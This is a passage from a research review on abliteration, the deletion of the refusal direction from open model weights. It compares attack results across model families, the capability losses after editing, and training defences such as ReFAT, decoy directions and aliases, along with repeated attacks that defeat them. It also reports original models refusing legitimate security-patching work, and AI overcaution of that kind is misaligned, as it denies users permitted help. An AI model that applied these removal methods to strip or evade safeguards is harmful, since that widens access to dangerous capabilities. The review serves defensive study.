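A person who wants a model without refusals can try several methods and keep the best result, so this comparison uses the most successful of Young's four methods. The newer model kept more refusals than the older one in the OLMo pair (10.8% against 3.6%) and the Qwen pair (14.0% against 3.9%). The two models were nearly equal in the Mistral pair (4.0% and 3.7%), and the newer model kept far fewer refusals in the Gemma pair (0.6% against 26.6%).

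Even these figures are upper bounds, because a longer search or a larger permitted change might remove more refusals. Young tested eight edited models published by other people, and four of them refused less than Young's best edit of the same original. A public version of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4% of the requests, compared with 14.0% for Young's best edit. For Olmo-3.1-32B, the figures were 0.7% and 10.8%. These versions changed the responses to harmless requests more than Young's edits did, but their average scores on five capability tests were within a point of the originals'.

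Young's comparison also leaves out fine-tuning, which had already removed refusals from recent versions of Gemma, Qwen and gpt-oss. The 65.0% refusal rate for Olmo 3.1 after projected deletion therefore measures how well the model withstood one method in one limited search. Someone testing a new model before release could easily mistake a failed edit for a robust safeguard. Young recommends using at least one method of each type and several random seeds, and having people check some of the answers the automatic judges disagree on.

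### Possible causes

Some apparent differences between models may come from the edits themselves. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) examined two models labelled as abliterated and found that they had undergone different procedures, which left different patterns in their activations. Comparing published models by their labels can therefore mislead. Young applied the same methods to every model, so the differences in that study need other explanations.

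One reason is the position of normalisation layers. These rescale a vector to a standard size and then multiply each of its numbers by a separate learned constant, called a gain. In both Gemma models and both OLMo models that Young tested, normalisation comes between the edited matrix and the residual stream, so unequal gains can restore part of the refusal direction that the edit removed. For example, if the refusal direction is (0.6, 0.8), an edited output of (1.12, −0.84) has no component along it. Rescaling the whole vector keeps that component at zero. But gains of 2 and 1 change the output to (2.24, −0.84), which has a component of 0.6 × 2.24 − 0.8 × 0.84 = 0.67 along the refusal direction.

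Young tested a version of projected deletion that corrects for the gains. It lowered the refusal rate of all four models by between 3.1 and 19.9 points, with the larger drop in the newer model of each pair. Normalisation therefore explains some of the resistance, but not much of the gap between the two OLMo models, which narrowed only from 61.4 points to 57.0. The correction also badly damaged Gemma 4's other abilities.

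Plain deletion had at least some effect on Gemma 2, which has the same normalisation arrangement as Gemma 4, so normalisation does not explain why the edit failed on Gemma 4 either. In other Gemma models, researchers have blamed a few unusually large activations, which can dominate the difference between averages. Both of Young's Gemma models have large gains of this kind, so that explanation is also incomplete.

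The OLMo models have the same number of parameters and the same normalisation, so differences in training may explain why the edit affects them differently, although the newer one also handles attention differently. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, suggests why training might matter. If every example refusal begins with the same token, each one pushes the model's final activations towards that token's output vector. Refusal could then become concentrated along one direction, which a single deletion can remove. Varied openings would push the activations in different directions.

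Labunets measures this concentration by the stable rank, which is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest of them. It is 1 when all the rows point along one line and rises as they spread over more directions. For the first tokens that the training asks the model to predict, it has a simple form:

$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{1}{f_{\max}}$$

Here *f*_max is the share of refusals that begin with the most common first token. The stable rank is 1.25 if 80% of refusals begin with "I", and 10 if ten first tokens are equally common. The model's existing predictions and its later layers can distort this signal before it reaches the refusal direction. But in experiments with a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, Labunets found that more varied openings were associated with higher stable ranks in the activations and a weaker effect from deleting one direction.

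Young suggests this as a possible explanation for the OLMo pair. It would fit the success of arbitrary-rank ablation on Olmo 3.1, because that method does not require refusal to lie along one direction. But Labunets studied a single small model, and Young did not measure the stable rank in either of the larger ones. It is also unclear whether the newer Olmo learned from more varied refusals. The idea is plausible, and someone could test it directly because the developer publishes the training data.

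In a wider survey, *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026) applied the same edit to 24 open models from ten organisations, with 0.6 billion to a trillion parameters. The type of safety training and the architecture predicted the result best, while size did not. Phi-4-mini lost refusals across all subjects, but Mistral-Large and GLM 4.7 hardly changed. The Mistral Small models in Young's study lost their refusals easily, so even models from one company can differ, although the two studies used different edits.

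Hadetskyi and colleagues, who work for a security company that wanted a model to help with authorised hacking, calculated the direction from requests about cybersecurity. Refusals still fell most for misinformation, by 22.3 points on average, compared with 15.5 for cybercrime and 8.2 for copyright. The researchers suggest that refusals are easier to remove on some subjects than on others.

The trillion-parameter Kimi K2 came closest to losing its refusals in only one subject. On the study's own test requests, its refusal rate fell from 100% to 7% for cybersecurity and stayed at 100% for explicit content. The separation was much less clear on requests from public test sets, where cybercrime refusals fell only from 88% to 51%. The result still fits Joad and colleagues' finding that removing a direction derived from one kind of refusal may leave other kinds in place.

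These figures have the same weakness as Young's single-method results. Hadetskyi and colleagues used one fixed recipe for the main comparison and counted refusals by matching phrases. A model they class as resistant may only have needed a different edit, as Gemma 4 did.

Many recent models write out a chain of thought before answering, and Young cites work showing that this text can itself carry a refusal. The usual method measures the refusal direction at the last token of the request, but whether a model refuses could be determined later, during its reasoning. Young switched reasoning off for every model, including the two newer Qwen models, whose standard format begins with it. Reasoning therefore cannot account for the differences in Young's results, but the same edited models might refuse more or less often with reasoning on.

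## What edited models can do, and what else changes in them

An edited model that almost never refuses may give expert, wrong or incoherent answers. For this reason, Young counted broken output as a separate category in the November 2026 comparison. An edit may also change how a model responds to requests it never refused. Researchers have studied these effects by giving the same questions to a model and its edited version.

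### The cost in general ability

Arditi and colleagues found that deleting the refusal direction barely changed most test scores. Young's earlier study, *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (December 2025), found larger and less predictable changes. Young tried four abliteration tools on 16 chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Some tools did not work on some models, and full testing was expensive, so the before-and-after scores cover only three tools and three models. One of the tools searches automatically for a good edit, while the other two make a single edit with preset choices. These are the scores on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems:

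| Correct answers, % | Original | Automated search | First single-edit tool | Second single-edit tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 44.6 | 40.1 | 43.6 | 44.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 48.5 | 48.4 | 47.6 | 48.3 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 70.9 | 52.1 | 72.4 | 70.5 |

Both the largest gain (1.5 points) and the largest loss (18.8) come from Yi. Each score has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so the gain is probably due to chance, and so are most of the small losses. Only one of the nine edits did serious damage, mainly in mathematics. It also lowered Yi's scores by about 1.5 points on MMLU and on a test of common sense.

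Mathematics scores may fall most because one wrong step makes the answer wrong. If every problem took five steps and the model had to get all of them right, a score of 70.9% would mean that it got each step right 93.4% of the time, and a score of 52.1% would mean 87.8%. A drop of less than 6 points per step would therefore lower the overall score by nearly 19 points.

The spread depends on the combination of tool and model. The search program limits how much an edit changes the first-token probabilities of harmless answers, but that measure was a poor guide to mathematical damage. Young reports the change as a KL divergence, which is zero if the edit leaves those probabilities unchanged. It was 0.04 for DeepSeek, 0.25 for Yi and 0.32 for Mistral, but Mistral's mathematics score hardly changed. An edited model can begin its answer as before and still make a mistake later in the calculation.

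Young suggests that refusal and mathematical reasoning may share some of the model's internal mechanisms. The other two tools left Yi's mathematical ability intact, which seems to be evidence against this, but they may also have removed fewer refusals. Young measured refusals only for the search program and ran each edit once, so the study cannot show whether the suggestion is right.

Poor implementation is another possible cause of the damage, and in 2026 a practitioner tested this on Qwen3.5-27B. A popular edited version was made with a rough script that takes the direction from one fixed layer and never checks the result. The practitioner made a second version with Arditi and colleagues' full procedure, which also rejects directions whose removal disturbs answers to harmless requests. Before the test, the practitioner had bet that about three quarters of the damage came from the rough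 script.

The careful edit recovered only about an eighth of the accuracy that the rough edit lost on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The original model scored 58.4%, the rough version 51.3% and the careful version 52.2%. The careful edit did remove refusals more thoroughly. Of 39 harmful requests, the original refused 35, the rough version 7 and the careful version none.

This result comes from one model and one test, and TruthfulQA may be a special case. Many of its questions concern conspiracy theories, stereotypes and misinformation, so the caution that leads a model to refuse may also help it avoid repeating falsehoods. In Arditi and colleagues' results, Llama 3 lost most on TruthfulQA. Some of the loss on this test may therefore be hard to avoid, whereas someone editing Yi could have avoided its loss in mathematics by using a different tool.

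### The jailbreak tax

People can also get past refusals without touching the weights, using specially written prompts known as jailbreaks. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, asked how good the resulting answers are. Harmful answers are hard to grade, because judging a weapon design takes an expert, and there is usually no unrestricted version of the model to compare with. Nikolić and colleagues therefore made Llama 3.1 models refuse harmless questions with known answers, in mathematics and biology. They then got past the refusals in several ways and compared the models' accuracy with that of the originals:

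$$\text{tax} = \frac{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{bypassed}}}{A_{\text{original}}}$$

Here *A* is the share of correct answers. The second figure counts only the questions that the model answered, so remaining refusals do not raise the tax. The 70-billion-parameter Llama originally solved 93.9% of the GSM8K problems. With the most damaging jailbreak, the tax was 91%, so the model solved only about 8% of the problems it attempted.

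The largest taxes came from jailbreaks in which another language model rewrites the request. Fine-tuning the refusals away and prompts containing many example answers produced small taxes, so the tax depends on the method used to get past refusals. Nikolić and colleagues did not test abliteration, but applying the same formula to Young's GSM8K scores gives a rough comparison. The tax is 26.5% for the worst edit of Yi, 10% for the automated edit of DeepSeek and at most about 2% for the other seven edits. The comparison is only rough because Young's models had never refused these problems.

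The loss in performance was no smaller for larger Llama models than for smaller ones. But *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that among newer models the average loss shrank as capability rose, from 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6.

### How the danger changes with size

None of these tests measures harmful ability directly. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, estimate it by multiplying two numbers:

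$$\text{effective dangerous capability} = \text{compliance} \times \text{accuracy}$$

Compliance is the share of dangerous requests about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks that the model answers. Accuracy is its score on WMDP, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions that test related knowledge but are harmless in themselves. To keep refusals from lowering this score, Dombrowski and colleagues take whichever of the four answer letters the model gives the highest probability, even if it would otherwise have refused. The safety gap is the difference in effective dangerous capability between a model with its refusals removed and the released version.

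In five Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, accuracy on biology rose with size from about 55% to about 85%, and removing the refusals hardly changed it. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, while the modified versions complied with up to 95%. If we take compliance to be 5% before and 95% after, multiplying the increase by accuracy gives a gap of 0.50 (0.90 × 0.55) for the smallest model and 0.77 (0.90 × 0.85) for the largest. The gap also grew with size in the Qwen 2.5 family.

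Larger released models contain more knowledge, but they still refuse most dangerous requests, so almost none of this growth shows up in their measured capability, which stays close to zero. The exception was Llama 3.3 70B, which complied much more often than the others even before anyone modified it.

The formula is crude, and Dombrowski and colleagues call it a proxy. Someone guessing at random would get a quarter of the questions right, so a model that knew nothing and answered everything would score 0.25. Correcting for guesses turns accuracies of 55% and 85% into 40% and 80%, so the largest model scores twice as high as the smallest. The formula also assumes that a model is as accurate on dangerous requests as on harmless questions. Picking the right answer from four is much easier than guiding someone through laboratory work, so the absolute scores mean little, and the comparison between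 model sizes is more useful.

Fine-tuning also tended to lower the quality of ordinary answers, while deleting the refusal direction had little effect. On 100 harmless trivia questions, a judge model usually rated the fine-tuned versions' answers 10 to 30 points lower than the originals', with smaller losses in larger models. The multiple-choice scores showed no such loss after fine-tuning, so a test of knowledge alone would have missed it.

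This seems to conflict with Nikolić and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning lowers accuracy only slightly. The training data may explain the difference. Nikolić and colleagues fine-tuned on legitimate questions and answers in the subjects they later tested, which gave the models practice. Dombrowski and colleagues used either 51 harmful examples or 50 or 1,000 harmless ones, none chosen to help with trivia.

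### Unwilling or unable

A model's refusal doesn't show whether it could have done the task. *Willing but Unable* (Carleo, Liguori and colleagues, 2026) tested willingness and ability separately in three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of programming models. The researchers wanted flawed code to train software that detects security flaws, so they asked the models to add one common, well-documented flaw to safe programs. They used 20 longer programs and 50 short ones, and ran every test three times. Code-scanning software checked the results, and two of the researchers reviewed everything it flagged.

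| Share of requests, % | Refused before editing | Refused after | Succeeded before | Succeeded after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, longer programs | 0.0 | 1.7 | 31.7 | 25.0 |
| 3B, short programs | 6.7 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 48.0 |
| 7B, longer programs | 73.3 | 0.0 | 21.7 | 90.0 |
| 7B, short programs | 4.7 | 0.0 | 94.0 | 89.3 |
| 14B, longer programs | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 88.3 |
| 14B, short programs | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 96.7 |

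The largest model succeeded least often before editing because it refused every request, but it did best overall afterward. The smallest model had rarely refused, so editing did not improve its success rate. The model often copied the safe program and added a comment, or changed the wrong part of the code.

The 7-billion-parameter model gives the clearest evidence that the edit exposed an existing ability. Before editing, it attempted about 27% of the longer programs and succeeded in about 81% of those attempts. Afterwards, it attempted all the programs and succeeded in 90%. It did about as well on the requests it used to refuse as it had on the others.

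Carleo and colleagues kept an edited model only if it passed a check on harmless prompts. Their results therefore show that an edit can leave this ability intact, but give little evidence of how often a careless edit would damage it. The task was also simple enough that the two larger models succeeded nearly every time.

Repairing real flaws is much harder. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Refusal*, tested Gemma and Qwen models and their edited versions on defensive security work. In one experiment, they asked Gemma to repair 59 known flaws in Java programs. They worded each request three ways: as an ordinary code review, as a review the user had permission to do, and in the language of cybersecurity. The table combines the last two.

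| Number of patches | Original, ordinary wording | Edited, ordinary wording | Original, security wording | Edited, security wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 59 | 59 | 118 | 118 |
| Usable patch | 32 | 40 | 21 | 80 |
| Program compiled | 11 | 19 | 5 | 39 |
| Passed every test | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

The original model produced far fewer usable patches when the request mentioned security, even if the user claimed to have permission. The edited model did equally well with either wording. This supports the complaint that refusals obstruct legitimate work. But very few patches from either model passed every test. The original fully repaired 15 of 195 flaws in Java, Python and C or C++ programs with ordinary wording, and the edited model repaired 10. The edit made the model much more likely to attempt a repair, but there is no sign that it made the model better at repairing flaws.

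Some other results are harder to explain by willingness alone. When Li and colleagues asked for the line of code containing a flaw, the edited Qwen's first choice was right 7.0% of the time, compared with 4.1% for the original. In an earlier round of the same task, both versions answered nearly every time, so extra answers probably don't account for the gain. The original may have given vaguer answers to requests about security without refusing them. Or the edited model, which Li and colleagues downloaded, may have differed from the original in some other way.

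### Changes where there was nothing to refuse

Fafuła looked for side effects of the edit in a task that the original models never refused. Models playing the research director of an investment fund read analysts' reports and a debate about a stock, then predicted whether it would rise or fall the next week. Fafuła tested the original and edited versions of Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 30B on 60 Warsaw stocks over 18 weeks and asked for each prediction five times, which produced 21,600 decisions.

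Even so, the edited models predicted a rise more often than the originals did, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma (95% confidence interval 8.5 to 16.0) and 7.4 for Qwen (5.0 to 9.7). Both versions of each model received the same material. The market rose over the period, but the difference also appeared in the weeks when it fell. None of the models showed any skill at picking stocks.

Average stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.109 in the edited Qwen and fell by 0.008 in the edited Gemma. Fafuła stresses that the two moved in opposite directions, though Gemma's change is too small to matter much. When asked to criticise their own decisions, both edited models wrote more but used fewer words expressing doubt. In Qwen, these words fell from 3.5 to 1.3 per hundred. Yet the edited models' predictions were as consistent across repeated runs as the originals', so an investor who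 judged the firmness of a recommendation by its tone could be misled.

The evidence for the change in optimism is stronger than for the other changes, because Fafuła preregistered that prediction. A second preregistered prediction, about very low confidence, failed. Fafuła finalized the list of doubt words only after the run, so the result based on it is exploratory.

Errors in the files that come with edited models can also look like effects of the edit. The edited Gemma came with an outdated template for formatting prompts, which garbled the instructions. Fafuła discovered this by checking the exact text that reached the model, then discarded the results and reran the test. An earlier pilot had compared model versions that had been compressed in different ways, and some of its findings disappeared once Fafuła used matching files.

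The final comparison does not establish what caused the shift in predictions. Both edited models came from the same maker, whose exact procedure is not public, and Fafuła did not compare them with models from which someone had deleted an unrelated direction. Perhaps any edit of similar size would shift the predictions. Fafuła also acknowledges that the optimism may reflect a general tendency to be positive or agreeable rather than anything specific to finance.

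### Bias without refusals

A very different test provides some evidence that editing can make a model more agreeable. Ko (2026), in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, asked two models and their edited versions about the political status of Taiwan. After editing, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt became more likely to answer yes to opposing claims. In one set of questions in Traditional Chinese, the probability of "yes" rose from 0.22 to 0.51 when Ko asked whether Taiwan is a country, and from 0.42 to 0.60 for whether it is part of the People's Republic of China. Someone who asked only one of these questions could mistake the change for a new political opinion.

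Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, tested whether removing refusals also removes political bias. Many people expect it to, particularly in models from China, where regulations forbid public AI services to generate content that undermines national unity. Ko wrote or borrowed pairs of opposing statements, one consistent with the position of the Republic of China (Taiwan) and the other with that of the PRC. The score for a pair is the probability that the model answers yes to the first statement minus the probability that it answers yes to the second. Scores run from +1 (full agreement with Taiwan's position) to −1 (full agreement with the PRC's). The table gives the average scores for 16 pairs about sovereignty.

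| Average score | Traditional Chinese | Simplified Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolt, original | +0.58 | +0.05 | +0.57 |
| Bolt, edited | +0.61 | +0.11 | +0.62 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, original | −0.07 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, edited | +0.20 | −0.15 | +0.20 |

In Bolt, the choice of characters affected the probabilities far more than the edit did. Traditional characters are standard in Taiwan and Simplified ones in mainland China, and Ko converted the statements between them without changing the words. The original Bolt gave "Taiwan is part of the PRC" a probability of 0.06 in Traditional characters and 0.91 in Simplified ones. Similar statements about Japan, New Zealand and South Korea showed no such gap, so poor handling of Simplified Chinese does not by itself explain the difference.

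The edit moved Qwen further but did not reverse its position. The edited model still agreed that Taiwan is part of the PRC, with probabilities of 0.77 to 0.98 depending on the script. It also kept using official Chinese names for the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown as if they were neutral terms.

The slant probably comes at least partly from the training text. In a sample of 740,000 Chinese web documents, Ko found that passages about Taiwan in Simplified characters used the PRC's terms 3.7 times as often as those in Traditional characters. A model trained to predict such text would learn to associate Simplified characters with the PRC's position. Abliteration removes a difference in how the model represents harmful and harmless requests, and there is no reason to expect this to remove associations learned from millions of documents.

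A short instruction worked better. When Ko added four sentences stating Taiwan's position to the edited Qwen's system prompt, the model's scores rose to between +0.93 and +0.97. The instruction supplied the facts the test covered, so this shows only that the model follows its prompt. An instruction stating the PRC's position would presumably work just as well.

### What an edit can reveal

Ko's questions about the 1989 crackdown show how a refusal can conceal knowledge. The original Qwen refused 23 of 27 open questions. In Traditional Chinese, it was about equally likely to agree that the army fired on civilians (0.57) and that it did not (0.58). A tester might have concluded that the model did not know what had happened. After the edit, it refused none of the questions and agreed with the true statement far more often than with the false one, a difference of 0.63. As far as Ko could establish,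 nobody had trained it on the history of 1989 in between. Ko confirmed that only the matrices named by the editor had changed, but this check could not rule out fine-tuning of those matrices.

The model could hardly have learned this history from having a direction deleted. In gpt-oss-120b, the refusal direction would take up about 6 kilobytes at the usual precision, and it comes from the model's own activations. It contains no facts about history, chemistry or programming, so anything a model edited this way can explain must already have been in its weights or in the prompt. Fine-tuning can add new information through its example answers, but ten or a hundred examples cannot teach a model much about a difficult subject.

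A correct answer from an edited model is therefore strong evidence that the original contained the knowledge, but a wrong answer is weaker evidence that it didn't. Someone who tested only the worst edit of Yi would have badly underestimated the original's mathematical ability. A model may also fail at a long task because it lacks tools or practice, even though it contains all the necessary facts. Developers cannot get a worst-case estimate before release by testing a single edited copy.

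## Training models to survive the loss of the refusal direction

Developers can abliterate their own models before release, and since 2024 several groups have used this to build defences. Some delete the refusal direction during training so that the model learns to refuse without it. Others change how refusals are worded, or hide the direction from anyone who tries to measure it. One recent method makes the model give false answers to dangerous requests instead of refusing. Most of these defences work well against the edit they were designed to resist but worse against other edits, and those tested against fine-tuning gave almost no protection against it.

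### Refusing without the direction

*Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) compared a model's activations on harmful requests before and after four kinds of jailbreak had rewritten them. The successful jailbreaks all moved the activations away from the refusal direction. Restoring the usual component along that direction mostly stopped the jailbreaks from working. This suggested that a model could be prepared for many attacks at once, with little compute, by deleting the direction during training and teaching the model to refuse anyway.

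Their method, ReFAT, fine-tunes a chat model on 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless ones paired with helpful answers. Slightly simplified, the loss is

$$L = -p\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harm}}\big[\log P(y \mid x,\ \text{no } r)\big] - (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harm}}\big[\log P(y \mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{safe}}\big[\log P(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here *x* is the request, *y* is the example answer, and 𝔼 is an average over the harmful or harmless pairs. The last two terms are ordinary instruction training. The first term applies to a share *p* of the harmful examples. For these, the training program removes the refusal direction *r* while the model reads the request.

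Suppose a model given the request about the flatmate's password has a 0.99 probability of starting its answer with "Sorry", but only 0.05 when *r* is deleted. The first word then adds 0.01 to the loss in the normal case and 3.0 without *r*, so nearly all the pressure to change comes from the case without *r*. Training can reduce that loss only by making the model's refusals depend on something that deleting *r* does not remove.

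Training also changes the activations, so Yu and colleagues recalculated the refusal direction every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. Their method needs about 1.5 times as many forward passes as ordinary fine-tuning. An older method, which searches for new jailbreak prompts throughout training, needs more than 2,500 times as many as ordinary fine-tuning.

They then deleted the direction from the finished models and counted harmful answers:

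| Harmful answers after deletion, % | Original model | Ordinary refusal training | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 53.3 | 50.8 | 10.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 85.6 | 70.0 | 21.1 |
| Gemma-7B | 92.8 | 44.2 | 18.8 |

Ordinary refusal training used the same requests and refusals without deleting the refusal direction, so comparing the last two columns shows what the deletion added. The side effects looked small. MMLU scores changed by less than a point, and the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding questions that the models answered fell by 4 percentage points for Mistral and hardly changed for the others. Some jailbreaks still worked on the defended Llama, particularly those that led it to answer in Italian or in slang. Yu and colleagues suggest using more varied requests to calculate the direction.

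*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) deletes the refusal direction at random places in the network during training. For each training example, the program picks each layer with a probability of one half, then each token within a picked layer with the same probability, so a given token at a given layer loses the direction about a quarter of the time. Some training answers also open with 20 to 25 tokens of harmful text before the refusal, an idea taken from Qi and colleagues' work on the first few tokens. Training took about 45 minutes on one GPU.

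After this training, deleting the direction produced harmful answers 0.2% of the time in Llama-3-8B, down from 92.5%. The rate fell from 78.9% to zero in Gemma-7B, but only from 90.4% to 36.9% in Llama-2-7B. The researchers measured the direction again in each defended model, so the attacks did not rely on an outdated one. On Llama 3 they also tried directions found in three other ways, including two based on Wollschläger and colleagues' cones, and none succeeded more than 1.3% of the time.

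The method seems to depend heavily on its settings. At a probability of 0.3 instead of 0.5, deletion still succeeded 73.5% of the time against Llama 3. At 0.7 it never succeeded, but the model refused 40.5% of harmless questions. A developer would have to find the right value for each new model. When Xie and colleagues recalculated the direction during training, as Yu and colleagues do, deletion succeeded 75.8% of the time, whereas Yu and colleagues reported 10.4% for the same original model. Xie and colleagues found the recalculated direction unstable, but the two groups' procedures also differ in other ways, so it is hard to say who is right.

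Xie and colleagues' defence also harmed Llama 3 more than the capability tests show. The model kept its MMLU score and lost 3 points on GSM8K, but its MT-Bench conversation score fell from 6.9 to 5.9 out of 10. It refused 29% of 200 harmless questions, compared with 20% after the same training without deletion. Xie and colleagues left fine-tuning outside the scope of their work, and Yu and colleagues did not test it either.

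### Explaining the subject before refusing

In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) train models to give longer refusals. They suspected that short stock refusals make abliteration easy by concentrating the refusal signal in one direction. They used GPT-4o to write longer answers to 4,289 harmful requests. Each answer contains a neutral overview of the subject, an explicit refusal and a short ethical reason, in that order. For example, when asked for ways to fake the sender of an email, the model spends a paragraph explaining what email spoofing is before it declines. They fine-tuned three chat models on these answers and 5,711 ordinary instruction pairs.

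All three models then refused all 550 harmful questions in a test. The researchers tried deleting the direction from every layer and several token positions, and kept the most effective edit that left at least 70% of the answers coherent.

| After abliteration, % | Refusals, standard model | Refusals, extended training | Coherent answers, extended training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 20.7 | 92.7 | 89.1 |
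| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.1 | 90.9 | 98.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.6 | 96.7 | 96.2 |

The refusal rate fell by at most 9 points, compared with about 80 points in the standard models. However, the judge that produced these figures only sorted answers into safe and unsafe, so an edited model that gave the neutral overview without the refusal would probably count as refusing, and one that wrote nonsense might too. A second judge gave similar results, between 89% and 95%, but it made the same kind of distinction.

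The reason for the effect is also uncertain. Abu Shairah and colleagues argue that longer refusals spread the signal over many dimensions, so that deleting one leaves harmful and harmless requests further apart inside the model. Their measurements support this for the two Qwen models. But distance alone cannot explain the result in Llama 2, where the two groups' averages were 61 units apart in the abliterated extended model, which refused 93% of requests, and 83 apart in the abliterated standard model, which refused 21%.

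Timing may matter more, because abliteration usually measures activations just before the answer begins. At that point a standard model is about to apologise, while the extended model is about to write a paragraph on the subject of the request, such as email, and refuses later. Labunets's account of refusal training is consistent with this. It found that varied openings made single-direction deletion less effective, and answers that open with the subject of the request begin with many different words.

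The training lowered MMLU scores by 0.6 to 1.3 points. Abliteration then did more damage to the defended models than to the standard ones. The smallest Qwen lost another 5 points on MMLU and became much worse at predicting ordinary text, which suggests that the edit removed something the model needed for other work. Abu Shairah and colleagues did not test the models on harmless questions that sound dangerous, or check whether the defense withstands fine-tuning. They acknowledge that the longer refusals may annoy users.

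### Hiding the direction

Abliteration works only if someone can find the refusal direction. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) leaves the refusal mechanism unchanged and adds a stronger, false signal alongside it. In each chosen layer, it repurposes an MLP neuron that has little influence on the model. The neuron reads the refusal component of the activation, *a*, and writes a large vector at right angles to the refusal direction. For harmful requests, the size of this decoy grows roughly with *a*². Subtracting the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones then gives mostly the decoy.

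In a two-dimensional example, the refusal direction is the first axis, with harmless requests at (0, 0) and harmful ones at (4, 0). For a request with refusal component *a*, the neuron adds a decoy of size 2.5*a*² along the second axis. This moves the harmful requests to (4, 40), so the measured direction is about (0.10, 0.995). An activation with a refusal component of 2 gets a decoy of 10, which puts it at (2, 10). Deleting the measured direction leaves (0.99, −0.10), so about half of the refusal component survives, whereas none would without the decoy.

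An activation at exactly (4, 40) still loses both components, because deleting the difference between two averages always makes the averages equal. The defence can therefore fail even when the direction the attacker measures is almost entirely wrong. With random decoys, deletion produced harmful answers from Llama-3-8B 72.3% of the time, only modestly below the 85.1% without a defence. So Muhamed and colleagues train the decoy vectors against a simulated attack. Each training step measures the direction in the defended model, deletes it, and adjusts the decoys so that the deletion changes the model's output as little as possible. This lowered the rate to 1.8%.

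Training takes about two minutes on one graphics processor and changes only some of the model's weights. The defended Llama lost 1.3 points on MMLU and answered 91.6% of harmless but dangerous-sounding questions, down from 94.8%. The researchers raised the share answered to 99.2% by deleting a direction associated with needless refusals. In defended models from five other families, deleting the refusal direction succeeded at most 8% of the time.

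Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, disguises the signal. In the simplest version, each matrix *W* that writes to the residual stream in the chosen layers becomes

$$W' = W - r\,r^{\top}W + a\,r^{\top}W$$

The first two terms are abliteration. The third writes a random vector *a*, the alias, wherever the matrix would have written *r*. Truong then adjusts the matrices that read from the stream so that they respond to the alias much as they used to respond to *r*.

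Truong reports the results as a refusal score, which is higher when the model is more inclined to refuse and is not a percentage:

| Refusal score | Before abliteration, undefended | After, undefended | After, with aliases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 10.0 | 5.7 | 7.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.1 | −16.0 | −1.3 |

The aliases recovered about half of what Llama had lost. Gemma's score stayed much higher than it would have without them but still fell far below the original. The method also cut Gemma's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.2% to 33.6%, a very large loss for a partial defence. Llama's accuracy fell by only 1.4 points.

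A third approach is to remove the signal that the attacker measures. *INSEP*, from researchers at the bank JPMorgan Chase, trains a LoRA to reduce the quantity

$$d = \frac{(\text{gap between the two averages along } r)^2}{\text{sum of the two groups' variances along } r}$$

while other terms in the loss preserve the model's original refusals and its answers to ordinary requests. A small *d* means that harmful and harmless requests overlap along *r*, so that deleting *r* removes little of the difference between them. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama, the training cut the squared distance between the averages from 5.06 to 0.05. Deleting the direction then gave an average harm score of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.54 for the undefended model.

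The researchers found another direction in the defended model that still separated the two kinds of request almost perfectly, but deleting it did not stop the refusals either. This direction seems to have tracked the content of the requests and played little part in the decision to refuse.

All of these defences fail if the original weights are available, because an attacker can edit those instead. They therefore cannot protect the thousands of models already in circulation. Truong acknowledges this and recommends the method for unreleased models.

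### Stronger attacks and outside tests

Someone whose first edit fails can try again. Muhamed and colleagues simulated this by deleting the refusal direction, measuring it again in the edited model, and deleting the new one, for up to eight rounds. They also ran an automated search. They compared their decoys with earlier defences on Llama-3-8B, including Circuit Breakers and RepBend, which retrain the model's activations on harmful text.

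| Llama-3-8B, % | Harmless questions answered | Harmful answers after one deletion | After automated search | Worst of eight rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.8 | 85.1 | 88.7 | not reported |
| ReFAT (Yu and colleagues) | 60.4 | 4.4 | 85.3 | 60 |
| Circuit Breakers | 95.6 | 1.1 | 24.0 | 75 |
| RepBend | 98.4 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 58 |
| Decoys | 91.6 | 1.8 | 18.0 | 65 |

All four defences look strong after the first deletion, but after repeated attempts, the models trained with each one gave harmful answers more than half the time in the worst round. The automated search defeated ReFAT almost completely but had little success against RepBend, so the choice of attack can greatly change how defences rank.

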